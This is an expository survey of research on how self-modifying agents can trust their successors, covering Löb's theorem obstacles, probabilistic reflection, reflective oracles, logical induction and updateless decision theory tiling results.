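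An obvious rule is to accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. A program with this rule wins, but Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting itself. An apparent improvement is to accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself at once, because PA proves "if X is a winner, then X is a winner". Unfortunately, it accepts everything else too:

1. Suppose PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Then X accepts Y.
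2. A winner accepts only winners. So if X is a winner, Y is a winner.
3. PA can follow lines 1 and 2, so it proves that if this conditional is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional. This holds for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate.

The post solves this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, *for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then neither can Y*. The previous argument breaks down because if X accepts Y and can't lose within n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n − 1 steps. The condition requires n steps, so the argument can't use Löb's theorem.

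We can show that X is a winner by induction on the number of steps. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose within one step. If PA's theorems are true, no successor X accepts can lose within one step either. X therefore can't lose within two steps, so its successors can't, and so on for every number of steps. X also accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner.

The argument that X is a winner uses the soundness of PA, so X can't make that argument in PA. X's proof about Y only compares Y with X, so it shows that Y is good only if X is good. A program that says yes to chocolate and accepts everybody can also prove that it is no worse than itself, so someone outside the chain has to know that the first program is good.

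The rule also keeps later generations from adopting stronger mathematics. Let Y follow the same rule with ZF in place of PA. If ZF were inconsistent, Y would accept every program and so could lose within two steps. For X to accept Y, PA would therefore have to prove "if X can't lose within two steps, then ZF is consistent". ZF proves that PA is sound for arithmetic, and hence that X can't lose within two steps. So if PA proved that statement, ZF would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. X therefore rejects Y, even though Y is a winner if ZF's arithmetical theorems are true.

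In a comment, cousin_it described another rule that someone called Wei had suggested, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. This rule is easier to check, but no generation can accept a successor that the first program would have rejected.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, uses the same chocolate problem but changes what the parent has to prove. He calls a program *good* if it says yes to chocolate and, for each successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good. The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. His program says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good.

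This program can approve itself. It says yes to chocolate and accepts Y only when T proves that Y is good, as the definition requires. T can prove this from the program's code, so the program accepts an exact copy of itself. It doesn't accept a program that refuses chocolate, because T would have to prove something plainly false. In this respect the definition differs from the failed standard Approved(b), which a proof of approval alone could satisfy. If T is sound, every program in every chain of accepted successors says yes to chocolate.

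Here T proves only that a proof will exist for each later successor, not that those successors are safe. As with Artemov's series, each case has a proof, but no single proof covers them all. This is enough for approval because Payor changed what a parent must show.

In the discussion, one commenter objected that many different predicates might fit the circular definition, so that two programs using different ones wouldn't trust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem answers it. If T proved that two such predicates agree on every program, they would make the same demands on successors and therefore would agree. T proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the predicates agree.

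Payor's program does reject a close relative, a program that accepts Y if T proves *that T proves* that Y is good. It does so because T can't in general derive "T proves φ" from "T proves that T proves φ". Payor takes this as a sign that his program still doesn't trust its own theory. The program is justified in accepting successors that keep the same kind of check, but not in acting on proofs in general. He calls the solution brittle and adds that a commenter named Giles had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

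A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests that Löb-like reasoning may matter most for cooperation between agents, and hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's Lemma. By this lemma, if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. For example, let φ be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. If each member agrees to cooperate once it has a proof that "if T proves φ, then φ is true", this policy supplies the lemma's assumption, so T proves that everyone cooperates.

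φ implies □φ → φ, so by D1 and D2, □φ implies □(□φ → φ), which implies φ by the assumption. So T proves □φ → φ. By D1, T also proves □(□φ → φ), and the assumption then gives φ. The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, so the result also holds for kinds of belief that lack positive introspection, such as Ahrenbach's.

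## Probabilistic reflection

In the register example, A1's argument failed because A1 needed to infer, for every action available to A0, that the action is safe if T proves it safe. With a truth predicate, A1 could state this in one sentence, "whatever A0 proves is true". No consistent theory that contains arithmetic has such a predicate for its own language. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a probabilistic substitute.

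### Why a theory cannot define its own truth

A truth predicate for T would be a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence φ, T proves

True('φ') ↔ φ,

where 'φ' is the code of φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬True('G'). But T also proves True('G') ↔ G, so it proves that G is equivalent to its own negation, and T is inconsistent. This is Tarski's theorem.

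Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language in a richer one, as ZF does for arithmetic. Another response is to leave sentences such as G neither true nor false. In a draft excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano and his colleagues find this unsatisfying because such a language cannot express which sentences are undefined, and these may include many useful statements about the system itself. They instead assign every sentence a probability.

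### The reflection principle

Let P assign each sentence a number from 0 to 1. P is *coherent* if it gives T's theorems probability 1 and their negations 0, and if P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). One can picture a coherent P as one unit of probability spread over the models of T, with P(φ) as the share on models where φ holds.

The system must also be able to reason about P, so T's language gets a new symbol for it. Below, P(φ) is the probability the system really gives φ, and P('φ') is the term for that probability inside the system's own sentences. The reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b,

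if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

A system that gives φ probability 0.7 is therefore certain that its probability for φ is between 0.699 and 0.701, or within any narrower interval around 0.7, but it need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7. The principle also limits the system's mistakes about its own probabilities. If it gives any positive probability to "P('φ') is at least a and at most b", then P(φ) lies in that range, because otherwise the system would be certain that it lies outside.

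Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* tests the principle on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If W is this sentence, then T proves W ↔ P('W') < 0.3.

1. If the system gave W less than 0.3, it would be certain that P('W') < 0.3. That is equivalent to W, so it would give W probability 1.
2. If it gave W more than 0.3, it would be certain that P('W') > 0.3, and so give W probability 0.
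3. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly 0.3.

No contradiction arises when P(W) is exactly 0.3, because the principle then covers only intervals with 0.3 strictly inside them, which contain numbers on both sides of 0.3. The system can be certain that P('W') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001 while giving a 30% chance to its being below 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being 0.3 or more. The 30% matches P(W), as it must, since W is the claim that P('W') is below 0.3.

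If the intervals included their endpoints, a and b could both be 0.3. The system would then assign probability 1 to the statement that P('W') is exactly 0.3. That statement implies that W is false, so W would have probability 0, which is a contradiction. The example also shows why the values 0 and 1 are not enough, since W can have neither.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth and gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities. This also avoids the contradiction, but an agent that weighs actions by their probable results would have to decide how to use a range.

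### The existence proof

The principle has to hold for all sentences at once, not just W, and the proof generalises a simple picture of the W case. Suppose the system is certain that P('W') is arbitrarily close to some number p, and let q be the probability it gives W. Then q must be 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.3, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 if p is exactly 0.3. The graph of q against p is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at p = 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0, so it crosses the diagonal q = p at 0.3. With closed intervals, the vertical drop would disappear, and the graph would jump over the diagonal without touching it.

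In the general case, a coherent assignment Q is a *match* for a coherent assignment P if Q assigns probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b.

- P has at least one match. Take a model of T, let the new symbol stand for P, and give probability 1 to everything true in the model.
- Any mixture of two matches is a match.
- If P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and their matches Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, then Q is a match for P. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some n on, so those Qₙ are certain of it and Q is too.

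The third step needs open intervals because the numbers Pₙ(φ) could approach an endpoint from outside the interval. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some P is its own match, and such a P satisfies the reflection principle.

The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no procedure for finding one. No program can compute P(φ) to within 1/4 for every φ, because such a program would separate the sentences that T proves from those that T refutes, which is impossible for a consistent theory that contains arithmetic. The same limit applies to every coherent assignment, reflective or not.

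A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the related objection that the proof does not show that P is definable in T's original language. This matters for successors because a parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model reads its successor's program, while here the parent has only a symbol and a list of facts about it.

### What the system gets wrong about itself

Let L be the sentence "my probability is less than 1", so that T proves L ↔ P('L') < 1. If P(L) were less than 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to L, a contradiction. So P(L) = 1, and the system assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P('L') < 1.

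It is also certain, for every n, that P('L') is greater than 1 − 1/n. No ordinary number is less than 1 but greater than all of these. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this to prove that a coherent system that satisfies the principle gives all its probability to nonstandard models, the kind that Herreshoff's descending theories also forced. The post traces this to countable additivity, the rule that infinitely many separate certainties combine into one joint certainty. It then constructs a measure that follows the rule only for finitely many sentences at a time and can satisfy a version of the principle while giving probability only to standard models.

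An outsider can correct for the error by reading every "less than" in the system's beliefs about P as "at most". One of the draft's coauthors thought the limitation was modest, saying in the discussion that he never relied on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers in code anyway. An agent on a real computer already has to allow for rounding and memory errors, so an extra margin that it can make as small as it likes makes little difference.

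### Certainty about the principle itself

A parent would like to know that its successor satisfies the reflection principle, and not just satisfy the principle itself. Let R be the statement "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle". The sentence L shows that the system must reject R:

1. Suppose R holds and P('L') < 1.
2. By the principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P('L') < 1.
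3. That statement is equivalent to L, so P('L') = 1, which contradicts line 1.
4. So if R holds, P('L') = 1 and L is false.

T proves this, and the system is certain of L, so it gives R probability 0. But R is true, so the system has the property that it is certain it lacks.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states the general theorem, which came out of an attempt to build a system that gives R a small positive probability and gains confidence by repeatedly conditioning on it. The theorem rules out this approach. The post also reports two positive results without proof. A system that satisfies the principle can be certain of its own coherence, and another system can be certain of R but then fails to satisfy the principle.

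One might also allow a margin of error in R. In the discussion of the theorem, a participant showed that the original principle implies a version with a margin for each sentence separately, but a parent would need one statement about all sentences. The participant believed Christiano had proved this impossible for small enough margins, but could not remember the details. Another way to weaken R, with a margin that varies from sentence to sentence, remained open.

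A much weaker principle, which requires only that the system's estimates of its own probabilities be right on average, may escape the theorem. For W, such a system could set P(W) to 0.4 while giving a 40% chance to P('W') being 0.1 and a 60% chance to its being 0.6. The average is 0.4, which is also the chance that P('W') is below 0.3, so the numbers agree. There is an argument, again from Kakutani's theorem, that a system can satisfy this principle and be certain that it does, though nobody had checked the argument when it appeared. The drawback, as the example shows, is that the system has only a poor idea of its own probability for W.

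### Trust in a successor

Suppose that a parent and its successor share the same reflective P, and that the successor does b only if P('Safe(b)') is at least 0.999. The parent then gives at most a 0.1% chance to the successor doing b and b being unsafe. If P(Safe(b)) is below 0.999, the parent is certain of this, and so certain that the successor will not do b. If P(Safe(b)) is 0.999 or more, the parent gives at most a 0.1% chance to b being unsafe. The parent can therefore accept the risk even for an action that it would not itself call safe.

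Löb's theorem does not interfere because the derivability conditions fail. If we read □φ as "P('φ') = 1", D1 fails for L, because L has probability 1 but the system is certain that its probability is below 1. If we read □φ as "P('φ') is at least 0.999", D2 fails, because two premises that each have probability 0.999 guarantee a probability of only 0.998 for a conclusion that depends on both.

The parent has this trust because whenever it is less than certain of φ, it is certain that it is less than certain. A consistent theory T, by contrast, cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. No program can compute P, so the argument describes an ideal and does not show how to build a trustworthy successor.

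Even for the ideal, the argument covers one action at a time. With ten possible actions, the worst-case risk is 1%, and with infinitely many there may be no useful bound. Requiring probability 1 does not fully fix this. The parent would then assign no risk to each particular action, but it may still give a low probability to the sentence "every action of the successor is safe", because in nonstandard models that sentence also covers actions whose code numbers exceed every ordinary number. The same gap between each case and all cases kept PA from proving its own soundness.

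The argument also assumes that parent and successor have the same beliefs, but a parent often builds a successor to act on later information. Philosophers have a separate principle for that case, also called Reflection. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) states it as the requirement that a coherent agent's degrees of belief match its estimates of its future ones. Defenders argue that agents who violate the principle will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Critics reply that this argument assumes agents are certain of their own degrees of belief, and a system that satisfies the 2013 principle is not. Zollman and Dorst conclude that the dispute depends on whether such uncertain agents are known to act reliably on their beliefs.

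After the 2013 result, Yudkowsky wrote that removing the Löbian obstacle would still take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. One commenter found a problem with using P in a simple decision. Let G be the sentence "my probability is less than 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and action B pays 5. A has an expected payoff of 9, but an agent that evaluates each action by supposing that it takes that action may still choose B.

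If the agent never chooses A, it assigns "I choose A" probability 0, and the principle makes it certain only that this probability is below every positive fraction. Within the system, the probability of G given A is then a ratio of two tiny unknown numbers. The agent may believe that this ratio is above 0.5 and so value A at less than 5. It then chooses B, which makes its belief that it never chooses A correct. The reflection principle does not rule this out.

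### Do the errors add up?

One kind of error could grow over a chain of successors because each agent knows the next one's probabilities only to within some margin. If the margin is always 0.001, an estimate passed down through a hundred generations could be wrong by 0.1. But the principle holds for every margin, so the first agent can use 0.0005, the next 0.00025, and so on, which keeps the total below 0.001 however long the chain is. Halving the margin each time takes one more binary digit of precision per generation, which a real machine could supply for a long time.

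The other is the risk that each agent knowingly accepts, which compounds over generations just as it does when tests replace proofs. Knowing the risk precisely does not reduce it. Later agents would have to use stricter thresholds, which the principle does not help them meet.

### Reflective oracles

In the discussion of the 2013 draft, a participant suggested computing each action's expected value directly, without supposing that the agent takes it. The participant believed that players who reasoned this way would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) bases a foundation for game theory on a simpler relative of the reflective P that answers questions about programs instead of sentences.

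*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a reflective oracle, which takes a program that can toss coins and a fraction p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself query the oracle, even about its own output. For example, a program D could ask whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, so it says yes half the time, and D outputs 1 half the time. This freedom at the boundary prevents the contradiction, as open intervals do in probabilistic reflection.

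With such an oracle, an agent can work out the consequences of its actions in a world that contains agents as powerful as itself. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each tries to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ends. If they instead ask the oracle which side is more likely to win, the only consistent answers make both players choose at random with equal chances, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

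The 2016 paper uses this to solve an old problem in game theory, which is to find a set of strategies that lets players learn about one another without ruling out what their opponents actually do. Its agents choose a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true. If they all do this, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to players who do not know which game they are in. Its strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

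No program can be a reflective oracle, because it would separate the programs that output 1 from those that output 0, which no program can do. A coherent P is uncomputable for much the same reason. The agents also take the oracle's answers as given. They can predict one another consistently, but they have no proof that the predicted behavior is good.

Such agents can also fall into the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that press the button unless the oracle assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. The oracle must then assign probability 1 at every stage to somebody pressing the button, and it can do so even if no agent ever presses it.

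Christiano's logic fails in a similar way. Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, for example by discounting the future, and then trying to prove that agents with a reflective oracle choose well.

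## Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model act only on proof. Most theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that assigns a probability and a utility to each possible result of an action and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent can build a successor whenever that looks like its best option. A small doubt about the successor lowers the expected utility of building it but doesn't rule it out.

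### Why the obstacle does not carry over

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for systems that assign probabilities to statements about themselves. The counterpart would be that a system certain of "if I give φ a probability of at least 0.99, then φ is true" must also be certain of φ. This fails when φ is 0 = 1. A sensible system gives 0 = 1 almost no probability and knows that it does. It is therefore certain of the conditional, because it knows the "if" part is false, but it isn't certain of 0 = 1. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory T can't prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1, so the same argument doesn't work for T.

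The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem also breaks down at line 6. That line requires a system that gives L a probability of at least 0.99 to be certain that it gives L at least that probability. A system that knows its own probabilities only to within a margin can be certain only that the probability is above a slightly lower figure, such as 0.9899. The difference can be arbitrarily small, but the later lines work only if it is zero.

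Armstrong thought that a system could now trust its future copies without weakening its axioms, and that the main task left was to find probabilities that were both well defined and computable. Demski and colleagues point out that he didn't prove that any such agent tiles. He had removed a reason to think that these agents must fail, but they could still fail for other reasons, such as poor beliefs about their successors or a way of choosing that gives them a motive to replace it.

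### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. It comes close to the computable theory Yudkowsky had asked for in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, but does not satisfy the 2013 reflection principle exactly.

The method starts from an argument for the laws of probability. If someone's degrees of belief break those laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that they will accept and that will lose them money whatever happens. This assumes the bookmaker has worked out every logical consequence of what both parties know. A reasoner with limited time will always lose to such an opponent, since it can't know the truth of every mathematical claim. Garrabrant and his colleagues require only that the reasoner not lose without limit to opponents who also have limited time.

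Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A separate program keeps proving theorems, which gradually settles some of the bets. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable process whose prices no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and his colleagues construct one by choosing prices each day at which a growing list of traders can make almost nothing, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

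For example, if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this very distant digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents until someone computes the digit. The price of the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 30 cents" approaches 30 cents as n grows, much as the reflective system gave the corresponding sentence a probability of exactly 0.3.

### What an inductor believes about its later beliefs

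The self-trust theorem is the result that matters most for successors. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly, the theorem states that for any probability p,

Pₙ(φ is true and Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p · Pₙ(Pₘ(φ) > p) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ tends to zero as n grows. The sentence φ and the day m may change with n, as long as a program can generate them quickly enough. The exact statement uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, because a later price might sit almost exactly at p.

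Suppose an agent assigns Safe(b) a probability of 0.6 today and expects another month of calculation to change this to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. Take p = 0.8. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its later probability will be above 0.8, so the theorem requires it to assign at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to "b is safe and my later probability is above 0.8". It assigns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The agent thus trusts its later judgement that b is probably safe, although it hasn't yet done the calculation behind it.

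Traders enforce this trust. Suppose a share of "b is safe and the later price is above 0.8" costs 30 cents on the market, while a share of "the later price is above 0.8" costs 50 cents. A trader buys one share of the first and sells 0.8 of a share of the second for 40 cents, leaving a profit of 10 cents. If the later price turns out to be 0.8 or less, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If it is above 0.8, the trader owes 80 cents but holds a share now worth at least that much. If this mispricing continued, the trader could profit without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually correct it.

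The theorem does for probabilities some of what the soundness schema would do for proofs. An agent can learn that a claim is probably true if its later self will be confident of it, without having to believe the claim already. Because of the incompleteness theorems, however, if PA is consistent, an inductor that learns from proofs in PA assigns PA's consistency a probability that approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1.

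### The limits of the theorem

The guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues remark that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and that it can even be fully confident of a falsehood and later revise that belief. The error εₙ tends to zero, but the theorem gives no usable bound on how long that takes. It therefore guarantees nothing on the particular day when an agent must decide whether to build a successor. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems.

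The theorem also deals with one claim at a time, so it doesn't show that everything a successor does will be safe. Its most important limit is that it covers only beliefs. Two agents with the same reliable beliefs can choose their actions by different rules, and an agent that trusts its future beliefs may still want to change its future choices.

### Good probabilities and a bad decision rule

This can happen in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Demski and colleagues use. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise.

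Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory, the two best-known accounts of rational choice, takes the result into account and refuses to pay, since paying now only loses $10. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. So if the agent can rewrite itself before the toss, it will install a rule to pay. Its design therefore doesn't tile, even though it faces no Löbian obstacle and has no false beliefs.

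Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues write that nobody seems to have published a tiling theorem for UDT before their paper.

One definition of tiling uses trust between *agent-moments*, which are agents at the moment of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to changes that would remove those properties. Trust is relative to a particular set of possible changes, so an agent might trust its later self under one set but not under a larger one. The definition also covers trust between different agents, such as a person deciding whether to trust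 an AI, or an AI deciding whether to let a person shut it down.

### Choosing the whole policy

In Demski and colleagues' model, a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and observations include the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to take particular actions in response to other observations. Each self-modification has an imitation that modifies nothing. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also go through the same motions without altering them. The *effective policy* is the agent's outward behaviour after all self-modifications have taken effect.

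UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses the one with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Its tiling theorem needs only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which says that a policy's utility depends only on its effective behaviour. Under it, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for running on one kind of chip or being written in C++. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise penalise every agent that keeps its design.

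The proof is that for any self-modifying policy, there is a policy without self-modification that has the same outward behaviour. Policy Fairness implies that the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying. An agent that settles every action in advance makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust. No powerful agent could work this way either, because it would have to solve every problem it might face before it began. The theorem is therefore inconsistent with the Vingean principle.

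### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, chooses an action only for the observation it has made. It still uses its original probabilities, but is uncertain what it would do in response to other observations. This is more realistic but creates a new difficulty.

Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. Someone tells it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other attempt, red is worth $5q and green $10(1 − q), so it presses red when q is more than 2/3. It can do this on both attempts and get $5, although it could have had $10. An agent like this would gain by turning itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

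A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming Policy Coordination: if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, when the agent judges it separately, is at least as good as the agent's own action. The theorem follows quickly, but only because the assumption already rules out bad decisions like the red-button one. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it doesn't explain how an agent could come to trust its way of deciding.

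Their main theorem comes closer to an answer. Suppose an agent acts in the morning and again in the evening, and in the morning it can rewire itself so that it must take action X in the evening. The theorem assumes Limited Self-Modification, meaning a change can fix only one other action and can't force further self-modification. The agent then compares rewiring with its ordinary options as follows.

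1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then taking X in the evening anyway. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening action.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best morning action on the supposition that the evening action will be *whichever one belongs to the best combination*. This is the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. The argmax of a quantity is the option that makes it largest.
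4. The evening action from the best combination is the same as the evening action that looks best when the agent considers it separately. This is Action Coordination, and it excludes cases like the two buttons.
5. The agent is certain that in the evening it will take the action that looks best separately, because it knows that it follows UDT 1.0. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The supposition in line 3 therefore adds nothing to what the agent already believes, and the value in line 3 is simply the value of its best ordinary morning action.

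So rewiring is never worth more than the best ordinary action. The agent only has to know how it will decide in the evening to reach this conclusion, without working out what it will do, as the Vingean principle requires.

The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but if modifying itself and waiting have the same expected utility, the theorem doesn't determine which it will do.

### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

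Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest of these assumptions to meet. Suppose the agent estimates that X is worth 12 and Y is worth 8, but hasn't yet worked out how its own rule will compare them. It thinks the rule has a 75% chance of picking X and a 25% chance of picking Y. If it leaves the choice until the evening, it expects 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11. If it rewires itself to take X, it expects 12, so it prefers to rewire.

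The agent could instead treat the rule's choice as evidence, reasoning that if the rule picks Y, Y must be better than it had seemed and is probably worth 16. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 16 = 13, and the agent has no reason to interfere. The assumption requires the agent to have at least this kind of confidence in every such case.

Demski and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong". They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent doesn't have to predict its action, but its estimate of the action's value must be either as accurate as if it had predicted the action or too high. They think this almost violates the Vingean principle.

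An overestimate is enough because the theorem concerns only what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly expected its evening choice to be worth 50 would also leave itself alone. An agent that knew it was bad at judging its successors' goals, as in the competence gap, might be right to distrust its evening choice, and it would not satisfy the theorem's assumption. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent will trust itself, but it doesn't show that the agent deserves that trust.

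The assumption plays much the same role as the soundness schema did for A1, since it lets the UDT agent infer "this action is as good as the best I can find now" from "my rule picked this action". But no counterpart of Löb's theorem prevents an agent from having faith in its later choices. The self-trust theorem shows that a computable reasoner can develop a related kind of faith, at least in its beliefs and in the long run.

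Demski and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. The agent has to estimate its own estimates, and the framework Christiano and colleagues developed for this isn't computable. Limited Self-Modification also excludes the changes that matter most in practice. Demski and colleagues expect some limit of this kind to remain, because a learning agent can't observe all the consequences of a change that permanently alters its behaviour.

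### Combining UDT with logical induction

Giving a UDT agent the beliefs of a logical inductor is an obvious next step, but the agent would then act on the inductor's original probabilities, which are nearly arbitrary. If it committed itself on day 1, it would be relying on beliefs it had formed before thinking about anything.

Demski and colleagues look for a rule for when a UDT agent should use what it has learned. In a variation on counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after seeing these tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses it might have shown, the agent should ignore them and pay, as with a fair coin. A UDT agent thus learns from evidence unless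 it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what an agent learns by calculating, but don't yet know how to achieve it.

Part of the difficulty is saying what the agent observes when it calculates. If it observes its complete list of prices, then the sentence describing tomorrow's list is far longer than any sentence that has a price today, so the inductor has no meaningful probability for it. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences, so that each day's change in prices counts as an ordinary response to an observation. Demski and colleagues note that his rules also permit a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that its prices won't change and so gives any change zero probability.

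Demski had already worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for logical inductors. He and his coauthors describe the result as not very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that a few further conditions on the long sentences would be enough for one. One condition is that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

### Weakening the assumptions

Demski presented a further theorem in *Communication & Trust* (2025). In his early 2026 note, *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he describes it as an incremental improvement. Demski and colleagues' paper had treated self-modification as a separate class of actions with known and certain effects. In the new model, the agent believes that any action has some chance of disrupting its own computation, which is closer to how a machine could damage itself by accident. Demski traces the work to Scott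 Garrabrant's suggestion to let different instances of a UDT agent communicate (abramdemski, 2025). Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous manuscript with no sign of peer review, addresses the hardest assumption. It first shows that a small failure of this assumption has a limited effect. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. In the example with X and Y, where leaving the choice open was worth 11 instead of 12, rewiring can look better by at most 1.

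The manuscript then lets the agent learn. In each round, the agent has an estimate for every combination of a present and a later action, tries combinations that promise a high reward, and corrects the estimates that turn out to be wrong. Under further conditions, the *average* of ε over all rounds tends to zero, as does the average error from the agent's other mistakes about its own choices.

The manuscript at first assumes, as one of these conditions, that the agent's evening choice doesn't depend on its morning choice. Suppose that morning action A gives a utility of 0.9 if the agent does X in the evening and 0.2 if it does Y, while B gives 0.8 and 0.1. A is better by 0.1 whatever the agent does in the evening. But if the agent believes that it tends to do Y after A and X after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The manuscript later replaces the assumption with a weaker condition, or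 drops it for an agent that commits itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

This exploration can lead to large losses. The agent can try the harmless imitation instead of carrying out irreversible self-modifications, but it must try every ordinary combination repeatedly. In the register example, it would write 1 and 7 many times, losing 1,000 each time. The manuscript acknowledges that an agent that acts only once can't use this method.

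An average that tends to zero is also weak protection against a single irreversible change. An agent could misjudge itself badly in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever. It would make only 20 of these mistakes in the first million rounds, and the average would still tend to zero. If the agent rewired itself in one of those rounds, it might not have another round in which to learn better. The agent in the manuscript picks its present and later actions together from one table, so it is closer to UDT 1.1 than to an agent that trusts choices it can't foresee.

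### Has the Löbian obstacle become irrelevant?

Demski thinks the proof-based approach is no longer the right one. In a discussion of his research plans, he wrote that he had lost interest in it because "probabilistic tiling results seem like they can be strong enough". He also thought their solutions looked much less suspicious. He would rather prove that a whole system has and keeps certain safety properties than prove that each of its actions is safe. He wants to make the assumptions as reasonable as possible, then check what happens when they are slightly false.

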